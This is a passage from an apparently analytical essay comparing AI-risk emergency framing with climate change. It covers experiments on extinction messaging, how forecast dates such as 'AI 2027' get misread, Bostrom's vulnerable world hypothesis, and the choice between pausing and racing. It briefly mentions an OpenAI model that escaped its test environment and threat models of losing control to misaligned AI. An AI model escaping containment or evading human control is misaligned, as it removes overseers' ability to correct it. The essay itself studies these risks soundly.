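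The other half of the formula, probability times damage, is less useful here. If extinction would kill eight billion people, even a 0.1 per cent chance means an expected loss of eight million lives. Multiplying that by an urgency of 0.2 gives a score of 1.6 million, which is 160 times the score for a flood that would certainly kill 10,000 people without intervention and that engineers have just enough time to prevent. Almost any risk of extinction would therefore count as an emergency, even if it were distant or unlikely.

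### Which climate objections get weaker or stronger

A short timeline weakens the objection that emergencies must be brief, since the decisive period might last only a few years. Ending the emergency would still be a problem, because a treaty's inspectors would have to stay for as long as anyone could build a dangerous system. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* expects "unending vigilance". On a long timeline, the objections about duration and fatigue apply to AI much as they do to climate change.

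The small number of developers weakens the objection that no government can command the whole world, because a few governments could restrain most of the leading companies. But the temptation to leave restraint to others remains. Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold games had only ten players, and every group still failed when the threshold was uncertain. Companies also have a large financial incentive to continue. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion from investors the day after the release of a statement criticizing its risk-taking, which now has over 1,000 signatories. Having few developers also strengthens the worry about emergency powers, since a president could order five companies to stop far more easily than rebuild an energy system.

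Disagreement among experts weakens the argument that "emergency" is simply the accurate word. Climate scientists can point to a temperature record, but nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous AI is. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren considers the poorer understanding of AI's effects the most striking difference between the two. This gap in understanding also strengthens the objection about false alarms. An OECD database classed Coxon's warning as a hazard rather than an incident because no harm had occurred (OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026)). If precautions work, the only visible result may be another year without a catastrophe, which is also what people would see if there had never been any danger.

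Hulme's complaint that one goal crowds out others applies more strongly to AI, because slowing AI would delay its benefits. Safety research and inspections would cost little compared with a new energy system, and governments can slow AI by refusing permission, without a wartime mobilization. The delayed benefits would be a greater loss than the money spent. Suppose AI would soon produce treatments that save a million lives a year, and a pause delays them by two years. Two million people would die as a result, so the pause would save lives on balance only if it lowered the chance of losing all eight billion people by more than 0.025 percentage points. Nobody can measure the chance of extinction precisely enough to say whether a pause would achieve so small a reduction.

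The objection that there is no cliff is weaker for AI, because loss of control might be a permanent threshold. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected gradual and manageable progress, now sees a meaningful risk of losing control in the very near term. Nobody knows where the threshold lies, so each more capable system adds some risk of crossing it, as each increment of warming does with ice sheets. The comparison with climate fails once the threshold is crossed. People can still prevent the next tenth of a degree of warming after passing 1.5°C, but they may have no way to limit the damage after permanently losing control of a superintelligence.

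## What experiments show about alarming messages on AI

Campaigners who want governments to restrain AI disagree about whether to talk about human extinction. Some critics say such talk distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring software and fake pornographic images. Others fear extinction themselves but think warning about it is a poor way to win over the public. Experiments offer little support for the claim that these warnings distract people, and somewhat more for the claim that they persuade poorly.

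### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The criticism that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms became prominent in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI everyday news. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from that year that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) argues that the focus on catastrophe has left a "visibility gap" between speculative risks and real consequences.

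One criticism of talk about extinction is that it increases hype and investment, and the hype then distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps. The success of ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which then led to the fear. More investment also would not necessarily make people neglect present harms, because companies have reason to worry about harms that damage their brands.

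If people have a finite pool of worry, those who hear that AI could cause extinction should care less about bias or job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times. Each participant read five of these items on one topic (existential risks, immediate harms or benefits), except for a comparison group that read none. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

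The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of present harms were less consistent:

| Rating of present harms | Change in the first test | Change in the repeat, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February 2024) | +0.12 |
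| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May 2024) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May 2024) | +0.11 |

Only the first rise remained significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not reappear in the repeat, where the reported P value implies a range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Half the participants in May were British and all those in the repeat were American, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

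The impact scale also seems to have worked poorly. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as the impact of immediate harms and even of benefits, which is odd if they were picturing the end of humanity. The capability and likelihood ratings are easier to interpret, and neither fell.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that Hoes called extinction "sci-fi doom" when announcing the results, so any bias she had would probably have favoured the distraction charge.

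These experiments tested what individuals think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) notes that the experiments don't show whether talk of extinction affects media agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Those are all limited in a way that worry apparently isn't. If a newspaper has room for ten AI stories a month and gives three to extinction, it has three fewer to give to hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi's participants faced no such trade-off, because the comparison group saw no headlines.

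Researchers would have to count news stories, grants and bills over several years to find out whether talk of extinction displaces other subjects. Competition is likely in some cases but not in others. A regulator with ten posts to fill must choose between experts on discrimination and experts on biological weapons, but a law requiring independent tests before a model's release could cover both dangers.

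### Which harms move people to act?

Even if talk of extinction doesn't harm other causes, it may not achieve much. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set.

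Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This method shows which messages people prefer but not how much any message affects them. Someone who finds all four messages alarming must still call one the least compelling. A theme's score also depends heavily on how its three messages are worded. One message about an AI therapist who made a user doubt reality lowered the mental health theme's average. Without it, the average rose to zero, meaning that people chose the theme's other messages as most and least compelling about equally often.

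Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and campaigning, at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction seriously and want a public movement, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction theme to fail. But they also recommend a strategy of the kind their organizations could carry out. They attribute the result to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and lack of personal experience with runaway AI, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate with AI.

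Social Change Lab's March 2026 trial came closer to measuring persuasion because it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms. Rogers, Levin and Eubanks (2026) report in *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* that it tested 11 arguments. The argument about AI's environmental impact increased people's willingness to act the most, and the one about extinction increased it the least. On the trial's index, the environment scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14.

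The index scores the harms relative to one another, so extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of readers were willing to act. Suppose 0 stands for no effect and 100 for the effect of the strongest argument, the environment. If reading about the environment raised willingness to act by 0.50 points on a seven-point scale, extinction's 14 would mean a rise of 0.07. If the environment raised it by only 0.05, the same 14 would mean a rise of 0.007, and the practical difference between the two arguments would be tiny. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, but that total doesn't show which argument persuaded them.

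If the groups were equal in size, each had about 315 people. Two groups of that size are enough to reliably detect a difference of a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, but not a smaller one, so harms ranked close together may not really differ.

The trial also linked action more closely to anger than to fear or anxiety. As in the Norwegian climate survey, this link doesn't show that the anger came first.

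Social Change Lab has ties to the movement that its main result favours. Its fundraising appeal on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, lists the Climate Emergency Fund as a recent donor. In 2026 the fund redirected over a third of its grants to campaigns about AI and data centres, and its director, Philip Eubanks, co-wrote the article about the trial. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but researchers still choose the arguments and their wording. Social Change Lab also warned in its appeal that messages that work in an experiment may fail in a real campaign.

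Extinction was a weak message for the general public in both the American and British tests. The strongest message differed, partly because Trippenbach and colleagues did not include the environment among their six themes. Jobs was the strongest theme in their test but did much worse in Britain. Participants in their focus groups cared deeply about work but often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected it with politics, which may explain the weaker British result.

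Concern is therefore a poor guide to action. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) cites other research by Social Change Lab in which AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern, and infers that warfare is the issue most likely to provoke protest. The trial gives a reason to doubt that inference. People mention job losses most often without prompting, yet job losses ranked well below the environment in the trial.

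Real campaigns fit the trial's ranking. Seattle residents sent their council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium on data centres, while a London march against AI in February 2026 drew hundreds of people. But a council can refuse the permits a planned data centre needs, and it has no similar decision to make about superintelligence. People may respond to data centres because they can see what to do about them, as the theory of fear appeals predicts, and not because they find warnings of extinction unconvincing.

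### Does a better story help?

Extinction messages may also be less effective because they are abstract. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Every story about an AI risk raised concern, and stories with an identifiable victim raised it more. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only hypothetical one about the future. The others came from news reports.

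This complicates the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that a message's theme matters more than how a campaigner presents it. A story about a danger that hasn't happened can evidently alarm people if it has a recognizable person in it. Extinction is harder to present this way because it would have eight billion victims, although a writer could follow one of them. The experiment measured concern, so it doesn't show whether the nerve agent story would have led anyone to sign a petition.

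Campaigners can also begin with familiar harms and work up to extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women gave continuous reactions to messages about AI. A case for safety rules worked with all of them when it started with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, and ended with future catastrophes. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to discuss every kind of risk, but to show that the order mattered, a researcher would have to give other groups the same material with the catastrophes first.

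FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and toward explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. A warning about catastrophe can follow this advice if it presents the catastrophe as preventable. According to its *Methods Supplement*, the institute finished its tests in August 2024, two years before the breakouts that Engagious used as an example.

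### The case for leading with extinction

Advocates who open with the risk of extinction can reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. A movement needs a few people who will devote years to it and officials who can change the law, and these people may not resemble the average survey participant.

Suppose a group sends 10,000 people a leaflet about jobs and another 10,000 a leaflet about extinction. The jobs leaflet produces 300 signatures and five long-term volunteers, and the extinction leaflet produces 60 signatures and 15 volunteers. If researchers counted only signatures, the jobs leaflet would look five times as effective, even though the extinction leaflet recruited three times as many volunteers. With only 315 readers per leaflet, they would expect about 0.2 volunteers from the jobs leaflet and 0.5 from the extinction leaflet, so they would probably see none from either. The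 British trial therefore can't rule out that extinction messages recruit more volunteers.

There is some evidence that the argument can persuade an interested audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median risk estimate afterwards was 70 per cent, and 96 per cent agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

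The 70 per cent is an estimate of what would happen if AI development continued unimpeded, not a forecast that disaster is likely. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. There was no comparison group, and the survey measured beliefs rather than later actions. The results show that a sympathetic or curious audience can be very alarmed by the end of an evening, but a movement would need to know how many were still involved a year later.

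The best evidence on how officials respond comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that talks openly about extinction and has won the public support of more than 100 British parliamentarians. This counts against the idea that the subject makes politicians stop listening. But nobody knows how many would have signed up after a briefing about children or fraud, and a politician gives up about as little by signing as a councillor does by voting for a climate emergency declaration.

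*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that the speaker's manner matters too, even in policy work, because listeners pick up on embarrassment and learn from an apologetic speaker to treat a belief in extinction risk as shameful. An experiment could easily test this by having an actor deliver the same words confidently to one group and nervously to another. The message tests used written text, so they may underestimate the effect a confident speaker can have.

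The other argument for leading with extinction is honesty, and survey results can't refute it. A campaigner who thinks AI will probably kill everyone but tells the public only about job losses hides the main reason for the campaign. Supporters might also be satisfied too soon. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and children will lead to audits and safety tests that also guard against catastrophe, but they concede that governments might stop at age limits. If they did, supporters who had never heard about the larger danger would have no reason to object.

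However, honest communicators can still choose which subject to raise first. A doctor can ask about a patient's cough before explaining that the scan shows cancer, and would deceive the patient only by never mentioning the cancer. The sequence that Engagious tested does eventually cover the worst risk.

### Believing in the danger without worrying about it

Polls suggest another reason why the prospect of extinction moves few people. *Effective AI Outreach* cites a 2023 survey of American adults in which 22 per cent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, but 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. The article assumes that everyone in the first group worries a lot. That would be unusual, since most people know they will die within 50 or 60 years and don't worry about it daily.

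Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction over the next century. An estimated 9 per cent of British adults named AI. Climate change came first at 58 per cent, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42 per cent.

The poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity may not show a dramatic change in opinion, because it named the danger and asked people to rate it, while the British survey required them to think of it unaided. A pollster would have to repeat one of the older questions word for word to measure how Coxon's resignation affected public opinion in September 2026. The message tests took place before the resignation, so extinction may now be a more familiar and persuasive subject than it was for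 their participants.

### Climate findings with and without an AI counterpart

The AI experiments repeat some of the climate research but leave out much of what critics of emergency language care about most.

| Finding about climate messages | Counterpart in these AI studies |
|---|---|
| Worry about a new threat does not reliably reduce worry about others | Yes, between different AI harms, in Hoes and Gilardi |
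| Frightening content can raise concern or intentions to act | Partly, since vivid stories raised concern |
| Anger is more closely linked to activism than hope is | Partly, since the British trial linked action to anger more than to fear |
| A gloomy message reduced effort on a real task | None |
| Fear levels off over a week of threatening headlines | None |
| Distress among young activists rises and may later fall | None |
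| "Crisis" and "emergency" barely change attitudes | None |

The largest gap in the evidence is about fatalism. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including feelings about AI and support for regulation, but not whether people thought anything could be done. A reader who rates extinction as more likely might have become more determined or more resigned, and the ratings would not show which. Climate experiments give only limited guidance, because people who hear that any company might build an uncontrollable system have less reason to think partial success will help than people who hear that every tonne of carbon counts.

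Hoes and Gilardi, Trippenbach and colleagues, and Social Change Lab all varied the danger they described, but none varied whether they called it an "emergency". Studies of climate wording suggest that calling AI an emergency in a single message would change little, although their participants had already been hearing "climate emergency" for years. "AI emergency" came into wider use only in September 2026, so researchers who test it soon can still find many people who have rarely heard it, and can repeat the test as the phrase spreads.

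## Forecast dates for AI as deadlines

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it, so campaigners who want to convey urgency may name a year instead. Climate campaigners did this with "12 years", which was only the early end of the IPCC's range. AI forecasts are easily reduced to a single year in the same way, because journalists ask for a date even when a forecaster has spread the probability over decades.

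Unlike the climate date, which was a deadline for governments to act, an AI timeline is an estimate of when companies will build something. It becomes a deadline only if nothing done afterwards can help.

### How "AI 2027" became a prediction for 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one ending, the AI kills everyone by mid-2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

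The year in the title was the authors' mode, the year they considered most likely. A forecaster's median, the date by which the event has an even chance of having happened, can be much later. Suppose a forecaster gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) an 8 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 18 per cent in 2027, 14 per cent in 2028 and 11 per cent in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but she sees a 74 per cent chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of that year, and her median is late 2029. A newspaper that reports her mode one year and her median the next will announce a delay of more than two years, although her forecast hasn't changed.

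Several newspapers made a mistake of this kind in January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint from the Guardian, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now put superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project objected that the Guardian had compared the mode (the most likely year) of an old forecast with the output of a new model. The new model also used the settings of another author, Eli Lifland, rather than Kokotajlo's.

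Their medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, moved less than the headlines implied:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| April 2025, with "AI 2027" | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

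Even when they published the scenario, both men thought AGI more likely to arrive after 2027 than by then. The April 2026 row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved the medians about a year and a half earlier because AI agents had improved at coding faster than expected. In August the group shortened its forecasts slightly again. The group accepts some blame for the confusion because it had not reported its old medians prominently.

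The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated the longer timeline as a retraction. He wrote that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry and felt that the forecasters had misled him. Marcus concluded that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term". He too was treating a range as a definite answer, because a median of around 2030 leaves a substantial chance of AGI before January 2029.

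Forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) all expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only a little.

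### What the current dates refer to

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's AI lab DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 per cent in an earlier interview, The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports. Minimal AGI means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. In November 2026 Legg gave a higher, provisional estimate of 65 per cent for minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

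OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, meaning a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. Fortune (2026) adds that the system could set its own research questions. The date is a target rather than a forecast, and OpenAI attaches no probability to it. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met its goals. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. Yet people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

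In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo alongside Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who is more sceptical of a sudden acceleration.

| Source, late 2026 | What would arrive | Date and odds |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Provisionally 65% before 2028, up from 50% in the earlier interview |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | Target of March 2028, no odds |
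| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027, perhaps 2028 or 2029 |
| Erdil | AI research that speeds itself up enormously without extra computing power | 10–20% within three years |

AGI could arrive by the date in Legg's forecast without anyone losing control, and people who had heard only "AGI by 2028" might then mock a prediction of doom that he never made.

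### When the year passes quietly

A researcher might warn of a 30 per cent chance that a dangerous AI system will exist by the end of 2028. Even if her figure is exactly right, there is a 70 per cent chance that no such system will exist by then. If she gives ten such warnings about unrelated dangers, about seven of the dangers should not arise by their forecast dates.

A quiet year should still cost her some trust. Suppose a listener begins by thinking it equally likely that she is right and that a sceptic who puts the chance at 2 per cent is right. If she is right, the chance of a quiet outcome is 70 per cent, and if the sceptic is right, it is 98 per cent. After a quiet outcome, the listener's trust in her should be 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.98), or 42 per cent. The same calculation works for other warnings:

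| Her warning | Chance of a quiet outcome if she is right | Trust in her afterwards (was 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, once | 70% | 42% |
| 30%, for three separate periods in a row | 34% | 27% |
| 90%, once | 10% | 9% |

If a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of dangerous AI by 2028, a listener who remembers that figure has little reason to dismiss her after one quiet year. But if a newspaper shortened her warning to the headline "dangerous AI by 2028", the listener will judge her as if she had said 90 per cent.

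Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year, by November 2027, if nothing slows development. The headline is "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". "Could" is accurate, but people who read only the headline won't learn that Christiano thinks such a system is twice as likely not to exist by then.

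If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to credit it, so the public can only ever see such warnings fail. To earn credibility, forecasters need to be right about something that happens earlier.

### Ranges, conditions and signs

A warning is more likely to remain credible after an uneventful year if it includes a range of dates, the conditions it depends on and signs that people can check in advance. People can easily drop the conditions when they repeat a forecast. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI is likely to "kill us all within the next few years". Kokotajlo replied that he did not expect everyone to be dead in a couple of years. He claimed that misaligned AI would probably be in charge by then unless AI companies slowed down substantially.

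Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has made all its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. This is clearer, and a successful pause would not count as a failed forecast. But after any slowdown, nobody can tell whether the forecast would have come true. Critics may reasonably see the condition as an excuse, especially if the slowdown was small.

Forecasts can reduce this problem by including signs that should appear before the main event. Unlike a slogan, "AI 2027" offers a long scenario that its authors can grade as events unfold. By their own assessment, progress has run at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. They were right that coding automation would dominate early 2026, but wrong that China would have merged its AI projects by the middle of the year.

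One of their simpler models gives a sign to watch, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that at an uplift of about 20 a company would rather lose all its human engineers than its coding AI. On these estimates, the amount above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

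| Month | Predicted coding uplift |
|---|---|
| August 2026 | 2 |
| January 2027 | 3 |
| June 2027 | 5 |
| November 2027 | 9 |
| April 2028 | 17 |
| May 2028 | 20 |

If uplift is still near 2 in June 2027, the forecast will look doubtful almost a year before its date. But this test is weak because estimates of uplift vary widely. A study by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR believed was too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated 4 on average. Forecasters would have to agree on a measure before the results came in.

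A campaigner could then say, "If nobody slows development, we see a 30 per cent chance of this by the end of 2028 and an even chance by 2032. If engineers at the leading companies aren't working five times faster by the end of 2027, we'll lower both figures." That is too long for a slogan, and an editor may cut it. "AI 2027" stressed its uncertainty several times, but some newspapers still reported a date with confidence.

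### Is it too late after AGI?

The claim that safety work must happen before AGI or not at all assumes a threshold. Even if there is one, a forecast date is a poor guide to which work is worth doing. Suppose people will permanently lose control in some year from 2027 to 2036, each equally likely, and a safety project will be ready at the end of 2029. The project has a 70 per cent chance of being in time, but anyone who treats 2027 as the deadline would cancel it. If 2027 passes without a loss of control, that chance rises to 78 per cent, because the project would be in time in seven of the nine remaining years. Yet the public may take the quiet year as a reason to stop listening.

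Other researchers think the danger builds gradually. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes two such accounts. Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption to accumulate until society can no longer absorb a shock. Jan Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each.

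On these accounts, work in 2030 still matters whatever anyone forecast for 2027. If a bank hands its lending decisions to AI, a later law can still require human review, though this gets harder once the staff who knew how to do it have left. Although the change is gradual, both accounts end in a state that people can't undo, with no obvious day on which to sound the alarm. Jedlička objects that they leave out how people would resist along the way. That is a fair criticism, and it gives campaigners another reason to keep working after a date has passed.

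AI research is gradually becoming automated. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its human researchers. By mid-August they did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work, although people still set the priorities. *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that there may be no clear point at which the technology suddenly goes from safe to dangerous. If so, "before AGI" is not a usable deadline, even for someone sure that AGI is close.

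### Living with a short forecast

People who work on AI risk constantly hear forecast dates for AI. Some describe fear and exhaustion, but their accounts don't establish how common this is or whether forecasts of near dates cause it.

The best-known expression of despair is Eliezer Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022, known as "Death with Dignity". Although it appeared on April Fools' Day, its pessimism was serious. Yudkowsky thought humanity would almost certainly not survive, and proposed that people help it die with more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of its odds of survival. Doubling the odds adds one unit wherever they start, so raising the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000 counts as much as raising it from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent.

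This gives people a reason to keep improving the odds however bad they are, so it is not strictly fatalism. Like the climate activists who try not to become attached to the outcome, they can make progress without expecting to win. Jeffrey Ladish replied that people should instead "play to your outs", a card-game phrase for playing for the cards that could still save a losing game. The two approaches may lead to much the same work, but Ladish's keeps people focused on winning.

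*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post from mid-2025, suggests that the slogan spread more widely than the arithmetic behind it. Its author, who joined the community around these ideas in 2011, reports people there saying that all that's left is to die with dignity, that saving for retirement is pointless, and that having children may be wrong. The author argues that frightening people makes sense in a burning house but not in one that sinks into quicksand over decades, because nobody can stay alarmed that long. The author also speculates that early trauma makes some people see doom everywhere, but admits that this would be hard to disprove.

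The author proposed that if January 2028 feels much like 2025, the community should reconsider its focus on doom. Someone replied that most people with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so a quiet 2028 would be weak evidence against their forecasts. The author hadn't known this, having mostly heard people worry about the next few years. Even people who discuss forecasts for pleasure had apparently reduced the range to its earliest years.

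A review could still help exhausted people, but it needs a better test than whether life feels the same. On Kokotajlo's figures, engineers at the leading companies should be working almost 12 times faster by January 2028. People who rearranged their lives around his forecast would have good reason to relax if the engineers are only three times faster by then, but not if they are ten times faster, even if life outside the companies seems calm.

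## Emergency powers, pauses and crash programs for AI

A government that expects dangerous AI within a few years may feel it has no time for ordinary politics. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. People who share this impatience have proposed measures ranging from halting AI development worldwide to racing to build it before other countries do.

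### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most sweeping case for new powers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

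Atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could build one from glass, metal and a battery. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

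- States cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Suppose one person in ten million would use a bomb that was easy to make. In a world of eight billion, that is 800 people. If each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year, the world should expect eight attacks a year. The police would have to stop about 99.9 per cent of them to reduce that to one a century. Bostrom therefore concludes that general protection against such inventions would take "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases in place before the invention exists. The Next Web (2019) called his options for making such a world safe "terrifying".

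Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The warning is serious because if a world government with total surveillance turned tyrannical, its opponents would have nowhere to organize.

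Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that repression may also create the people Bostrom fears. He names the effect after a character in a Chinese novel who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. If surveillance doubled the 800 would-be attackers in the example above, the police would have to halve the share of attacks they let through to keep the world equally safe. But a novel is not evidence of how often repression has this effect. Ćirković's remedy of reducing totalitarianism would also not be enough by itself, because halving the original 800 would still leave four attacks a year.

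He also wants researchers to map possible technologies so that they can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. In Bostrom's account, the physicist Leo Szilard wanted colleagues to stop publishing work on nuclear chain reactions, but few would listen if he gave no reason, and explaining would spread the idea. Anyone who published a map of the most dangerous technologies would face the same problem.

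The most advanced AI is currently closer to the real atomic bomb than to a hypothetical one that is easy to build, because training it takes enormous data centres, which inspectors can visit without watching anyone's home. But suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and that number halves every year. After ten years, fewer than 100 would be enough, and inspectors would be looking for hardware that fits in a cupboard. Narrow controls may therefore work only for a while, and a government that wants to avoid mass surveillance later has good reason to use that time to build other defences.

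### Halt or race

Szilard's story also shows that warning about a dangerous technology can speed up its development. Bostrom recounts that Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the danger of a nuclear weapon, and the government launched the Manhattan Project to build one as fast as possible. Many of the scientists justified their work by saying they feared Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but they carried on after Germany's defeat.

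Warnings about AI have split in the same way, into calls for a pause and calls for a crash program. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general systems until people know how to make them safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar forecast in his 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness", calling AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible, but he concluded that the United States must stay ahead of China. He expected the government to take charge of the effort. He also fears losing control of AI, but argues that a lead of a year or two, unlike a lead of two months, would leave time for safety work.

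President Trump's November 2025 executive order launching the Genesis Mission compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and to train AI on them for research. That is a much more modest task than building a superintelligence, so the comparison exaggerates the order's aims.

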